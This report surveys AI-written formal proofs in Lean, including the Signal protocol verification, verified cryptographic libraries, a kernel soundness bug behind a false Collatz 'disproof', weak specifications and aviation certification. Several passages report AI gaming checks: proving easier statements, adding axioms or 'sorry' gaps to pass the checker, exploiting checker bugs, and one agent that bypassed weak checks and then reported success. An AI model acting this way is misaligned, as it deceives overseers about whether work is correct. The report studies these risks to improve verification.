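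Failed attempts do not weaken the proof that the kernel eventually accepts. A model whose proofs are wrong 999 times in 1,000 can still be useful if each attempt takes little compute, because the kernel rejects the wrong ones. If the arguments were in ordinary prose, a reader would have to find the mistakes.

A model can also try to pass the check without proving the theorem, a form of reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task without doing it. It might prove an easier statement, add a convenient axiom, or leave a gap marked "sorry", which Lean accepts with a warning. Lean files can also run programs while Lean processes them, and these could interfere with the check. Lean's developers therefore recommend a separate tool called comparator for proofs from untrusted authors. It checks that the submission proves exactly the approved statement and uses only permitted axioms. Leonardo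 de Moura, Lean's chief architect, listed "No Reward Hacking" among Lean's attractions in an April 2026 talk, *Why Lean?*.

A language model can prove some open problems with little more than feedback from a proof checker. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* describes a system that solved nine of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem. The full system combined a language model with a specialised prover and a method for ranking and evolving partial proofs. The researchers later tested a simpler version, with only the language model and Lean's error messages, on the nine solved problems. It proved all nine, though at greater cost on the hardest. Because the researchers chose problems the full system had already solved, the test does not show that the simpler version would do as well on all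 353.

AI systems were soon writing proofs about software too. In a March 2026 talk titled *Lean*, de Moura reported that a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving had converted zlib, a widely used C library for compressing data, into Lean. The new version passed the test suite, and the AI then proved it correct for every input. De Moura wrote in his slides that "this was not expected to be possible yet". However, the proof applies to the Lean version, and most computers still run the C version.

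### The Signal proof

Signal's protocol encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 10 November 2026) presents proofs about libsignal, Signal's own implementation of the protocol. It describes them as the first to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

The proofs cover two parts of the protocol. The PQXDH handshake lets two people agree on a shared secret even if one of them is offline, and it protects that secret against future quantum computers. The Triple Ratchet then keeps changing the keys as the conversation goes on. In a much simplified version, each key comes from the last:

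kₙ₊₁ = H(kₙ),

where H is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Someone who steals k₁₀ can calculate k₁₁ but not k₉, so earlier messages stay secret. Cryptographers call this forward secrecy. To shut the thief out of later messages, the two phones also mix in a fresh secret s, so that kₙ₊₁ = H(kₙ, s). A thief who does not learn s cannot calculate the next key. This is post-compromise security. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved both properties, along with the secrecy of the handshake and authentication, which prevents an outsider from impersonating one of the two people.

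A program can follow a sound design and still be insecure, for instance if a coding error makes it reuse an old key. Chaudhuri and colleagues therefore worked on the compiled program, the instructions that an Arm processor executes, so they did not have to trust the compiler. CompCert addresses the same problem with a compiler that has been proved correct, which helps every program it compiles. A proof about compiled code covers only that code, so a new release of libsignal needs at least some new proofs.

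The paper and the press accounts together give this picture of the work:

1. AI agents wrote a Lean description of AArch64, the instruction set of 64-bit Arm processors, including its registers and memory and the behaviour of a Linux process.
2. People and models together translated Signal's security goals into Lean, and human experts reviewed every specification.
3. Other agents, running on Google's Gemini Carbon model, wrote the proofs without supervision. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specification.
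4. Agents audited the result and flagged about 1% of the code for people to examine.

The finished proofs are about 6.5 million lines of Lean. Tom's Hardware reports that 1.2 million lines cover the mathematics of the protocol and 5.3 million cover the machine instructions, so more than four-fifths of the proof deals with the step from design to running code. DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives a lower figure in its summary, "over three million lines".

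The mathematical part uses two styles of argument. Symbolic proofs treat encryption as perfect, so an attacker without the key learns nothing from an encrypted message. Computational proofs assume the attacker can run any efficient algorithm, including one that guesses, and show that the attacker's chance of success is negligible as long as certain mathematical problems are hard. Computational proofs are more realistic but usually more difficult.

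The team also tested whether the method could tell secure code from insecure code by putting two previously fixed bugs back into a separate copy of libsignal. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that in both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered code was insecure. Such a proof is much more informative than a failure to prove the code secure, which might only mean that the agents stopped too early. But the test covered only two bugs, both already known to the researchers. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, citing Ars Technica, reports that the researchers found no new vulnerabilities in the parts of Signal that they verified.

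### What the Signal proof takes for granted

Nobody has to read the 6.5 million lines of proof, because the kernel checks them. But the proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description whose accuracy the kernel cannot check. If those lines misdescribed a single instruction, the proofs could be valid and still not apply to the real processor. There is only about one such line for every 250 lines of proof, but 26,000 lines is still a lot to check for mistakes.

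The one per cent that the agents flagged is hard to interpret. If it means one per cent of the whole Lean development, that is about 65,000 lines, more than twice the length of the trusted part.

The largest assumption is about low-level cryptography. Libnanews' *Signal* explains that the proofs represent the cryptographic components by contracts, which state what each component should do, and by assumptions about their security. In the simplified ratchet, the proof would make two common assumptions, that H is hard to reverse and that the code for H computes it correctly. Others can prove separately that the code is correct, but no one has yet proved that any such function in use is hard to reverse.

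The result covers only libsignal as compiled for Linux on an Arm processor, and leaves out the rest of the Signal app and the phone. Any other implementation of the protocol would need its own proof, so a shared protocol is not enough to support ETV Bharat's headline, which says that the work proved WhatsApp's encryption too. Changing the keys also doesn't help someone whose phone remains under an attacker's control, since the attacker can steal each new secret as well. PQXDH is only partly "post-quantum". Libnanews notes that it protects the secrecy of messages against quantum computers, but that its mutual authentication still depends on an older kind of cryptography.

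### The cryptography underneath

Other teams have been verifying the kind of code that was assumed to be correct in the AlphaProof Code work. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) built CryptoProver and applied it to Curve25519-dalek, a library for the arithmetic behind many encryption keys. They also verified a previously unverified implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher against its published standard. They did not change the code that runs in either implementation. Both belong to families of cryptographic code that are used in deployed systems, including Signal.

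Several of the people behind CryptoProver had previously worked on neural network verification. David Dill and Clark Barrett helped develop Reluplex, and Nina Narodytska co-wrote the 2018 survey that traced the field's origins.

Microsoft has a similar project for SymCrypt, its cryptographic library. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) accompanies a public release of verified code, specifications and proofs for two standard algorithms, ML-KEM and SHA-3. ML-KEM establishes shared keys that should resist quantum computers, and SHA-3 computes a short fingerprint of any data. The researchers plan to release more as it matures.

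The SymCrypt team works from source code written in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. The tool Aeneas translates the Rust into Lean, where the team can prove that the code matches the standard. This is much easier than reasoning about machine instructions, but it also requires trusting the translation into Lean and the compiler that turns Rust into machine code. AlphaProof Code relies on neither, but it needed those 5.3 million lines.

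Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, take the same route with commercial AI provers. Their process has three parts:

- Translation tools, either Charon and Aeneas together or an alternative called Hax, turn production Rust code into Lean.
- Existing Lean libraries supply the mathematical definitions that the code should match.
- Two AI provers, Aristotle from the company Harmonic and Aleph from Logical Intelligence, fill in the proofs that remain.

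The provers come last in this arrangement. If the translator misrepresents a Rust instruction, or someone picks the wrong definition as the target, a prover may well prove something that is not true of the real program. AI systems also help draft specifications, which raises its own problems ("Who decides what should be proved?").

These proofs do not yet combine into a proof of everything that Signal depends on. To join two of them, someone has to show that the contract assumed in one is the contract proved in the other, for the same code. CryptoProver's proofs use a different verification tool from AlphaProof Code's, and SymCrypt is Microsoft's library, not Signal's.

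### How much labour the models save

Three of the projects offer a comparison with human work.

| Project | With AI | Without AI | Source of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrow checker for Move | 27 working days | 5–6 months | An estimate |
| Curve25519-dalek | 11.4 hours and $466.99 | 3 people for 5 months | An earlier proof by the original developers |
| Signal | 4 weeks | "years" | DeepMind's statement about such work in general |

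The first row comes from slides by Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit that develops Lean. Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Anthropic's Claude to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for blockchain programs. The borrow checker rejects programs that might misuse references to data. The proof is 39,000 lines long. Claude repaired broken proofs, copied successful patterns to similar cases and handled routine steps. Sergey still had to supply new proof strategies, and working out how to reason about functions that call each other took two days. The 5–6 months is a guess at how long he would have needed alone.

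CryptoProver has the most striking ratio, but its comparison is also the least equal. Sun and colleagues gave it the contracts for the library's public functions and a fixed, trusted collection of definitions, axioms and arithmetic facts. CryptoProver worked out the internal specifications and the proofs. As far as the figures show, the original developers had no such starting point for their five months of work. Deciding what each function should do and which facts to trust can take a good part of a verification project.

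DeepMind's project took four weeks of calendar time, with nine named researchers and an undisclosed amount of computing. According to UA.News, the researchers acknowledged that earlier verification by Signal had made their work faster. *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes the part of that verification done by the French firm Cryspen. Cryspen's proofs covered only the core of Signal's new post-quantum code and ruled out certain crashes, among other things. Signal's engineers rerun the proofs automatically whenever the code changes. Cryspen thought at the time that verifying all of Signal was "still some distance away".

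Maintaining a proof may matter as much to a software company as writing it. Signal's code changes regularly, and a four-week project for each change would be too slow for most releases. Repairing an existing proof after a small change should take far less work. Repair was among the jobs Claude did well in Sergey's experiment, but none of these three comparisons measures it.

### A false proof gets through

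An unreliable author can produce a reliable proof only if the checker is sound. In July 2026 Lean's was not.

The Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem, is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", produced with AI assistance. It had no gaps marked "sorry". Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a slightly outdated copy of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language.

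The disproof was invalid because it exploited a bug in the kernel. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", the statement that can never be true. Every statement follows from False, so anyone with that proof could have "proved" any claim, including that an insecure program is secure.

De Moura's postmortem, which the forum user skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, traces the bug to how the kernel handles nested types. A tree defined as a node that holds a list of smaller trees is a nested type, because its definition refers to lists of trees. To process such a definition, the kernel generates a simpler auxiliary type and checks that. But the auxiliary type omitted any parameter that a type's contents never used, so the kernel never checked the expression supplied for that parameter. Kumar's proof put an expression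 there that broke Lean's rules and used it to derive a contradiction.

Lean's front end would have caught the bad expression, but the proof bypassed that check by running a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel. An honest mathematician was therefore very unlikely to run into the bug by accident. According to Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* (2026), Comparator did not protect against the bug because it relied on the same kernel.

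Nanoda checked the place that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had a separate fault. It failed to check a type's name in expressions that extract one part of a larger object, and the hidden expression was of that kind. Jeremy Chen had reported this fault, and Bailey had fixed it, a week before the report about Lean's kernel, so only people with an old copy of nanoda were exposed. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the repair to Lean, suggested another explanation, that models had recently become good enough to find such bugs.

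Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report and released a corrected version the same day. The kernel now checks the parameters it used to drop.

Six days earlier they had fixed a different soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean FRO considered that bug less serious because only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and such a program already had simpler ways to cheat. Comparator blocked the exploit. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a third way to prove a false theorem, using a fault in Lean's function for extracting parts of a text, which lies outside the kernel. The software security firm came across the fault while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review.

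### Why more than one checker

Using two proof checkers gives less protection than their separate error rates suggest. If each missed one bad proof in a thousand, purely at random, both would miss only one in a million. But Kumar's proof in the Collatz case combined two specific faults, and a model that searches for any way past the checkers may find such combinations more often than they would occur by chance. Checkers can also share a bug, as when a third one, lean4lean, had the same fault as the official kernel because its author had carried over that part of the design.

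Even so, the second checker made the false proof harder to construct, because the proof needed two unrelated bugs instead of one. An up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected it. Lean FRO has promised to invest in more testing and more independent checkers. It reported in the notes for a later release that some of the kernel bugs fixed in that release could get past comparator unless the user also ran an external checker such as nanoda.

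Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post prompted by the Collatz case, questions how much Lean does in its kernel, though it concedes that people have found soundness bugs in other proof assistants, including Isabelle. Isabelle's usual logic builds data types from simpler rules, outside the kernel. A mistake in that construction normally leads to a failed proof, whereas a mistake in Lean's kernel can lead to a false theorem. This approach requires more machinery outside the kernel and more work each time someone defines a type.

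The stakes have risen because people now accept proofs that no one can read. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics. He published it as roughly 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Lean FRO ran the checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day. The article argues that such results can be trusted because the kernel has several versions in different programming languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. That is a fair argument if people actually run up-to-date copies of the other versions.

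A mathematician can read the statement of the Riemann Hypothesis, which takes a few lines, but Signal's specifications and processor description take 26,000 lines. Even a perfect set of checkers would not make them easier to review.

### The companies

Several firms now sell AI-written proofs or the tools to produce them. Harmonic and Logical Intelligence make the provers that Klaus and two colleagues used. All three researchers work for Runtime Verification, which verifies software for clients. Chuyue Sun and Clark Barrett list a company called &Truth among their affiliations on the CryptoProver paper. Google did the Signal project for free and has not said whether it will offer a commercial service.

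The large companies are also involved in the shared infrastructure. De Moura works for Amazon's cloud division as well as Lean FRO. Five of the six steering committee members of CSLib, a Lean library meant to do for computer science what existing libraries do for mathematics, have ties to Amazon or Google DeepMind. De Moura gave his April talk, seven months before DeepMind published its result, to introduce Signal Shot, a public effort to verify Signal in Lean.

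Most of the evidence about AI provers therefore comes from people with an interest in their success. This matters less for formal proofs than for most corporate claims, because DeepMind and Microsoft have published theirs and anyone can run a checker on them. But a checker can't confirm claims about time and cost, such as the four weeks reported for the Signal proof, or show how many attempts failed.

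### What this means for AI systems

AI-written proofs can make the code a model writes more trustworthy, along with the software the model runs on or acts through. A programming agent could deliver a proof with each program, and the customer could run a checker instead of relying on the agent's assurances. ETV Bharat reports that Kohli and Chaudhuri also hope to extend the approach to medical devices and power grids. Some researchers expect verification to become a normal part of software development because proofs will take little work to produce ("What do researchers expect next, and where do they disagree?").

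The proofs still cover only what someone specified. One programmer who attacked a program verified in Lean found two bugs, neither of them in the proven code. The first let an attacker make the program unusable, which no specification had ruled out. The other was in the runtime, the C++ code that executes Lean programs.

AI provers could also help neural network verifiers, for example by helping to verify proof checkers such as the one researchers wrote in Imandra for Marabou. Proofs about compiled code might help verifiers account for rounding, because a compiled program fixes the order in which a processor performs a network's operations. However, these proofs would need a description of the processor that includes its floating-point arithmetic, and large networks mostly run on graphics chips, where the order can vary.

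None of this shows that a network behaves well. A proof that a drone's software runs its network correctly would still hold if the network labelled a pond as grass.

An AI prover could attempt a theorem about the network itself, but it would meet the same obstacle as α,β-CROWN. Conventional programs usually have a structure that lets a short argument cover infinitely many cases, as two steps of induction proved 0 + n = n for every whole number. The people who wrote the program had reasons to expect it to work, and a proof can make those reasons precise. Training produces millions or billions of weights without such reasons. Unless someone finds a regularity in the weights, the prover has to bound the outputs and split the cases like any other verifier, and writing Lean faster does not reduce the number of cases.

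## Who decides what should be proved?

Local robustness is popular with researchers because specifying it doesn't require defining a pedestrian or a correct diagnosis. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues call it one of the most pervasive properties in verification in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*. Each specification needs only a picture, a label and a permitted change ε, so a short program can produce thousands. Writing the ACAS Xu properties, by contrast, required people who knew how aircraft avoid each other.

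### What local robustness leaves out

A proof of local robustness covers only the region around one chosen input, such as a handwritten 7 whose pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, may each change by up to 0.1. The proof doesn't cover another person's 7, because some pixels will differ by nearly 1 where one has ink and the other has blank paper. Proving robustness around all 10,000 pictures in a test set still covers only the regions around those pictures. To conclude anything about a new picture, an engineer has to assume that it resembles the ones in the test set, and ordinary accuracy figures rely on the same assumption.

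Limits on individual pixels also match real changes poorly. Sliding the 7 one pixel to the right leaves it a 7 but turns some pixels at the edge of the stroke from white to black, a larger change than any useful ε allows. A uniformly grey picture, with every pixel at 0.5, is within 0.5 of every possible picture, so at ε = 0.5 the regions around a 7 and a 3 both contain it. The network gives the grey picture a single label, so it cannot be robust around both digits unless it gives them the same label.

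A network that labels every picture as a 7 is perfectly robust, which is one reason why researchers report certified accuracy instead.

Despite these gaps, the property is useful. If ε is so small that no permitted change alters what the picture shows, two different labels within the region can't both be right, so every counterexample reveals a real mistake. Robustness at that size is therefore necessary for correct recognition, though far from sufficient. If engineers can show that a camera's noise never changes a pixel's value by more than ε, a robustness proof around the noise-free picture also shows that noise won't change its label. Developers can reuse the underlying calculation, which bounds a network's outputs over a set of inputs, for almost any other property that someone can write down.

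### Attempts at richer properties

Some rules should hold for every possible input. A bank might require that a higher income never lowers an applicant's credit score if nothing else changes. To check this, a verifier can analyse two copies of the network together, searching for inputs x and x′ that are identical except for a higher income in x′, such that f(x′) < f(x). A proof that no such pair exists also covers applicants who appear in no data set.

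Local robustness is hard to extend to the whole input space. If a network's scores vary continuously and it uses more than one label, it must switch labels somewhere, and inputs on either side of the switch can be arbitrarily close together. No such network can satisfy the rule that a small change never alters the label. Researchers therefore have to weaken the rule, for example by exempting inputs whose top two scores are close.

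Fairness has several formal definitions, and they can conflict. Dolcetti and colleagues distinguish group fairness, which requires similar rates of each outcome across groups, from individual fairness, which requires similar results for similar people. Suppose a lender approves everyone who earns above a threshold, and 60 of 100 applicants in one group do, compared with 30 of 100 in another. Changing only an applicant's group never changes the decision, so the lender passes the kind of test that Tumlin and colleagues ran with NNV3. But it fails group fairness, because the approval rates are 60% and 30%. Lowering the threshold for the second group could equalise the rates, but then some decisions would depend on the applicant's group. Engineers can formalise either definition, but somebody must first choose which one to use.

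Engineers can avoid defining the right answer by comparing two networks. If they compress a network f to fit on a small chip, they can require the output of the compressed version g to stay within 0.1 of f's. Suppose f(x) = ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1, and compression changes the weight from 1 to 0.9, so that g(x) = ReLU(0.9x). The difference is 0.1·ReLU(x), which never exceeds 0.1. A verifier that bounds the two networks separately finds only that f lies in [0, 1] and g in [0, 0.9], so it can't rule out a difference anywhere from −0.9 to 1. To prove the 0.1 limit, it has to track both networks together, and VNN-LIB 2.0 lets engineers write a single query about both. Because the original network is the specification, the compressed version can repeat all of its mistakes and still pass.

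Researchers can cover more realistic changes by generating them with a formula or a trained network. A simple model of fog replaces each pixel value x with (1 − t)x + 0.8t, where t is the thickness of the fog. At t = 0.5 a black pixel goes from 0 to 0.4, four times the change that ε = 0.1 allows, yet the verifier has only one number to vary. A trained network can do the same for changes that are hard to write as a formula, such as rain or wear on painted lines. The specification then contains a network and, as with the taxiing aircraft, the proof covers only the pictures that this network can produce.

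Engineers can also use a learned concept in place of the missing definition of a pedestrian. They could train a detector network p(x) to score how likely a picture is to show one, and require the car's network to brake at half strength or more whenever p(x) ≥ 0.9. A verifier can treat this rule as an ordinary specification that covers both networks. But if the detector scores a pedestrian in dark clothing below 0.9, the rule doesn't apply, and the car can hit the pedestrian without violating the specification.

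Dolcetti and colleagues think that even identifying the properties worth proving is harder for systems that generate text or pictures. They suggest reinterpreting robustness to mean that similar inputs lead to similar content, and verifying that a model was not trained on copyrighted material. The second property concerns the model's history, whereas a specification is usually a condition on inputs and outputs.

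### When proof is no longer the expensive part

Conventional programs need specifications too, but when a proof took years, writing the specification was often a small part of the work. Suppose a project needs 10 weeks for the specification and 90 for the proof. If proofs become 100 times faster, the total falls from 100 weeks to 10.9, and the specification accounts for 92% of it. Another hundredfold gain saves less than a week. The start-up &Truth claimed gains of this size when it announced $70 million in funding on 29 October 2026. It attributed a gain of at least a hundredfold to AI in general and a further hundredfold to its own proof automation. Kim (2026), in *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*, points out that the announcement included no benchmark results for either.

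Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected this shift, writing that once verification is automatic, the challenge will be knowing whether the proven properties are the ones people cared about. By September 2026, Tolmach and Klaus, who work at the verification firm Runtime Verification, thought the shift had happened. Their article *The proof is in the spec* (2026) discusses a post by Boris Cherny, who leads work on Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny had asked Opus 5.5 to formalise a software toolkit, the Claude Agent SDK, using mostly Lean, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed changes that fixed bugs.

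Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but say that such a run does not yet show whether the code is correct. A poor specification does limited harm in a search for bugs, because a programmer can confirm each reported bug in the code. A claim of correctness can't be confirmed this way. If the AI has misunderstood what the software is for, its specification can contain the same misunderstanding, and the proof will still succeed.

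One way around this difficulty is to prove properties that do not depend on the program's purpose. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude began with fuzz tests, which feed a program many unusual inputs to see if it fails, and turned them into mathematical specifications. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*, the proofs run to about 180 million lines and show that 239 entry points, where other software calls a library, will not fail under the stated conditions. The project also revealed bugs, including one in an image decoder that took almost 64 megabytes of input to trigger.

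The proofs assume single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors and running in a modelled Linux environment. They also show only that the libraries don't crash, and an image decoder that returned a black square for every file would meet that standard. Freedom from crashes plays much the same role in software verification as local robustness does in work on neural networks, because it is easy to state for almost any program but is weak evidence that the program does its job.

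Cryptographers have an advantage because public standards define exactly what many algorithms should compute. Apple verified its code for ML-KEM and for ML-DSA, a digital signature algorithm, against the official US standards. Help Net Security's *Apple makes its quantum-resistant encryption open source* (2026) reports that the verification exposed a missing step in an early version of ML-DSA, which could have produced incorrect output in rare cases. Ordinary testing would probably have missed it. Most software has no such standard. The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* gives social media services as an example where it is hard to distinguish correct from incorrect behavior.

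### Specifications drafted by language models

Developers have also started to give this work to language models. Soteria's model drafts formulas from a written policy, and Claude drafted specifications from tests. Google's zerocopy team is building Anneal, a tool that uses Lean specifications written in the comments of Rust code. Lean FRO describes it as designed for AI agents. Anneal is for "unsafe" Rust, which allows operations that the compiler cannot check. Programmers normally explain in prose why these operations are safe. If an operation is too opaque to analyse, the author can state its behaviour as an axiom. Lean accepts axioms without proof, so if an AI agent writes a false one, every proof that uses it becomes unreliable.

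Tweag (2026) describes an experiment with the opposite arrangement, in which a specialist in formal proof wrote only the specifications and left all the code to a language model. He found the model's ability to write proofs very promising but was not convinced that this was a good or efficient way to program. He admits that it was a single small trial.

People without that training seem to fare worse. *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, a newsletter by an expert in TLA+ (a language for describing how systems move from state to state), reports that 4% of the TLA+ specifications on GitHub now contain the word "Claude". It calls what beginners produce with AI "not good", but bases that judgment on a case study, which can't show how often such drafts fail.

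Some faulty specifications are easy to notice because correct programs fail them. For example, a program that sorts in ascending order, as people want, will fail a specification that demands descending order. A specification that is too weak is more dangerous, because the proof can succeed even when the program is wrong. One test for sorting programs in *The Specification Spectrum* checks only whether each number in the output is no larger than the next. The table shows which programs would satisfy that condition, and three stricter ones, for every list of numbers.

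| Program | In order | In order, same length as the input | In order, same values, ignoring repeats | In order, same values, equally often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts correctly | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Always returns an empty list | yes | no | no | no |
| Replaces every number with 0 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Sorts, but drops repeated numbers | yes | no | yes | no |

Only the last column captures what people mean by sorting. Each of the others would allow a machine-checked proof that a useless or faulty program is "correct".

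A specification can also be trivially true. Soteria's cancellation rule applies to every call of the type "Cancel". If a language model drafted the rule with a tool name that the airline's software never uses, the rule would apply to no calls, so every plan would satisfy it and the monitor would never block anything.

### Checking the draft

Engineers can test a specification on deliberately broken programs, as the table does for sorting. If one satisfies the specification, the specification is too weak. How much this reveals depends on which broken programs they try. An engineer who tried only the program that returns an empty list would reject the first condition but accept two others that are still too weak. Chaudhuri and colleagues did something similar when they put two old bugs back into Signal's code. Human experts had also reviewed every specification. If a rule may be trivially true,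 engineers can look for a realistic case to which it applies.

*Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026) discusses a less demanding approach that grades specifications against traces, which are records of what the running system did. If a trace contains something the specification forbids, either the specification or the system is wrong. Traces are much less useful for detecting weak specifications, because a specification that permits everything agrees with every trace.

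Tests that do not depend on the specification can find defects that a proof misses. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports on security software written by an AI agent and checked by GNATprove, a program verifier. GNATprove could not detect some defects, so the researchers also used human review of the specifications, tests of whether the software worked with other implementations, and known-answer tests, which compare its output with published examples.

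Encryption shows why a published example helps. One natural property to prove is that decrypting an encrypted message gives back the original. A program that leaves every message unchanged satisfies this property, but its output won't match a published example of a correctly encrypted message. *The Prover Is the Judge* also found that when the checks were weak, the agent tried to bypass them and then reported success.

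Even a good specification may not describe the program that people run. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and several partners, produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model generated a reply, so that customers can tell whether a provider has substituted a cheaper model. The developers proved in Lean that the protocol is sound. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the system exists in three versions (a paper, a Lean protocol and the running code), and the team does not promise that they agree. Someone has to read the Lean statements to check, and the developers provide an interactive visualiser to help. The proof shows only which model produced a reply, not whether the reply is true.

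### Warnings from practitioners

June Andronick and Gerwin Klein lead Proofcraft, a company that works on the proofs for seL4. In August, Proofcraft (2026) announced a proof that seL4 on 64-bit Arm processors prevents applications from learning information without authorisation, subject to a published list of assumptions. Two months later, Inc. Russia reported Andronick and Klein's concern that using AI to write specifications may give developers a false sense of security.

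The article gives no place or date for their remark. It also describes CryptoProver's work on Curve25519-dalek as verification of Signal's protocol, so its paraphrases may not be exact. But the concern is reasonable because, unlike a failed proof, a successful proof of a weak specification gives nobody a reason to investigate.

Will Wilson, the head of Antithesis, objects to relying on proof alone. According to Inc. Russia, his company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and its own tests then found more flaws in the verified code. He also says that a proof does not protect against failing hardware or user mistakes. Wilson has a commercial interest in this argument, because Antithesis sells testing. Antithesis runs customers' software in a simulation full of hardware failures, network faults and odd timing (Fortune, 2026).

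The report of Wilson's experience does not identify the flaws. If they violated a property that someone had proved, the verifier was unsound or the proof relied on a false assumption. If the proofs did not cover them, the specification was too narrow, and a better prover would not have helped. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, considers the second kind of flaw unavoidable, because designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once real people use an application.

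Apple, which does not sell a testing service, had an official standard to verify against but still kept its conventional tests, simulations and independent reviews. It told Help Net Security that combining these with formal verification gives the strongest assurance.

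## What evidence do regulators and standards bodies ask for?

Apple could decide for itself how much evidence was enough, but a company that wants to put software on an aircraft has to convince an authority, such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) or the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Both have a well-established way of judging software, which requires developers to explain why each part of a program is there, though it does not require mathematical proof. Nobody can give such an explanation for the weights of a neural network.

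### From a requirement to a line of code

Developers of aircraft software mostly follow DO-178C, an industry standard from 2011 that both authorities accept. The evidence they need depends on what a software failure could do. A failure at level A could bring down the aircraft, one at level D would have minor effects, and one at level E would not affect safety.

At the stricter levels, developers start from what the aircraft system must do, derive requirements for the software, and refine them until a programmer can implement each one directly. A requirement might be to turn on a warning light whenever the tanks hold less than 500 kilograms of fuel. The programmer writes the comparison fuel < 500 and records which requirement it implements. A tester works from the same requirement and tries 499 and 500 kilograms. Reviewers then follow the links in both directions to find requirements that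 have no code, which means a function is missing, and code that has no requirement, which may do something nobody asked for.

Developers also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the program the tests exercise. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At level A, they must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the result on its own. If the tests never run a line, then a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the line shouldn't be there.

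### Why a trained network breaks the chain

*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a talk for the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, explained why neither requirements tracing nor structural coverage works on a neural network. Layers, neurons and weights do not represent design choices that anyone could trace to a requirement. Structural coverage fails because it is too easy to achieve.

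A single test can achieve full statement and decision coverage of a neural network's code without revealing a wrong weight. For example, a program that runs the two-neuron network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) would loop over the neurons, multiply the input by each weight, and keep the result only if it is positive. At x = 1, the first neuron's result is positive and the second's is negative, so this one test executes every statement and both outcomes of the decision. If training had set the second weight to −3 instead of −1, the same test would still give full coverage and the right answer, 1, but at x = −1 the network would return 3 instead of 1.

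The program that runs the network is ordinary software, and DO-178C works for it, but there is a gap between the requirements and the trained weights. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write many of the aviation industry's standards, formed a joint committee on the problem in 2019. SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) set out where existing standards fall short and what a new one would have to provide.

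An alternative is to stop prescribing steps and ask for certain results. The FAA's *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (2023), a report that the agency sponsored, considers process-based certification insufficient for machine learning and explores "Overarching Properties". Under this approach a developer argues three things:

- The stated behaviour is what people actually want.
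- The system shows that behaviour under foreseeable conditions.
- Anything in the system beyond what that behaviour needs does no unacceptable harm.

A formal proof could support the second claim. The third is harder to support for a neural network, because nobody can identify which weights are unnecessary.

### Credit for proof

Aviation has had rules for using proofs as evidence since 2011, when DO-333 appeared as a supplement to DO-178C. The supplement lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis if the notation has a precise mathematical meaning, the method is sound, and they justify every assumption. They still have to run some tests on the real hardware.

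A proof executes no code, so it produces no structural coverage. Developers must instead show that they have proved each requirement for all conditions, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the program contains no unintended data flows or superfluous code.

A neural network can satisfy the first of those demands, since a sound verifier can prove a requirement such as y ≤ 1.5. The obstacle is writing a complete set of requirements, since engineers often choose a network because they can't write down everything it should do.

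Networks that compress an existing table, such as those in ACAS Xu, are an exception because the table is a complete specification. Yet *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) observes that researchers have used verifiers to prove only selected properties of such networks, beginning with the ten in the Reluplex work. Nobody has used them to prove that a network agrees with the original policy at every point on the input grid, which is the standard the paper sets for its own approach.

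### Aviation's new texts

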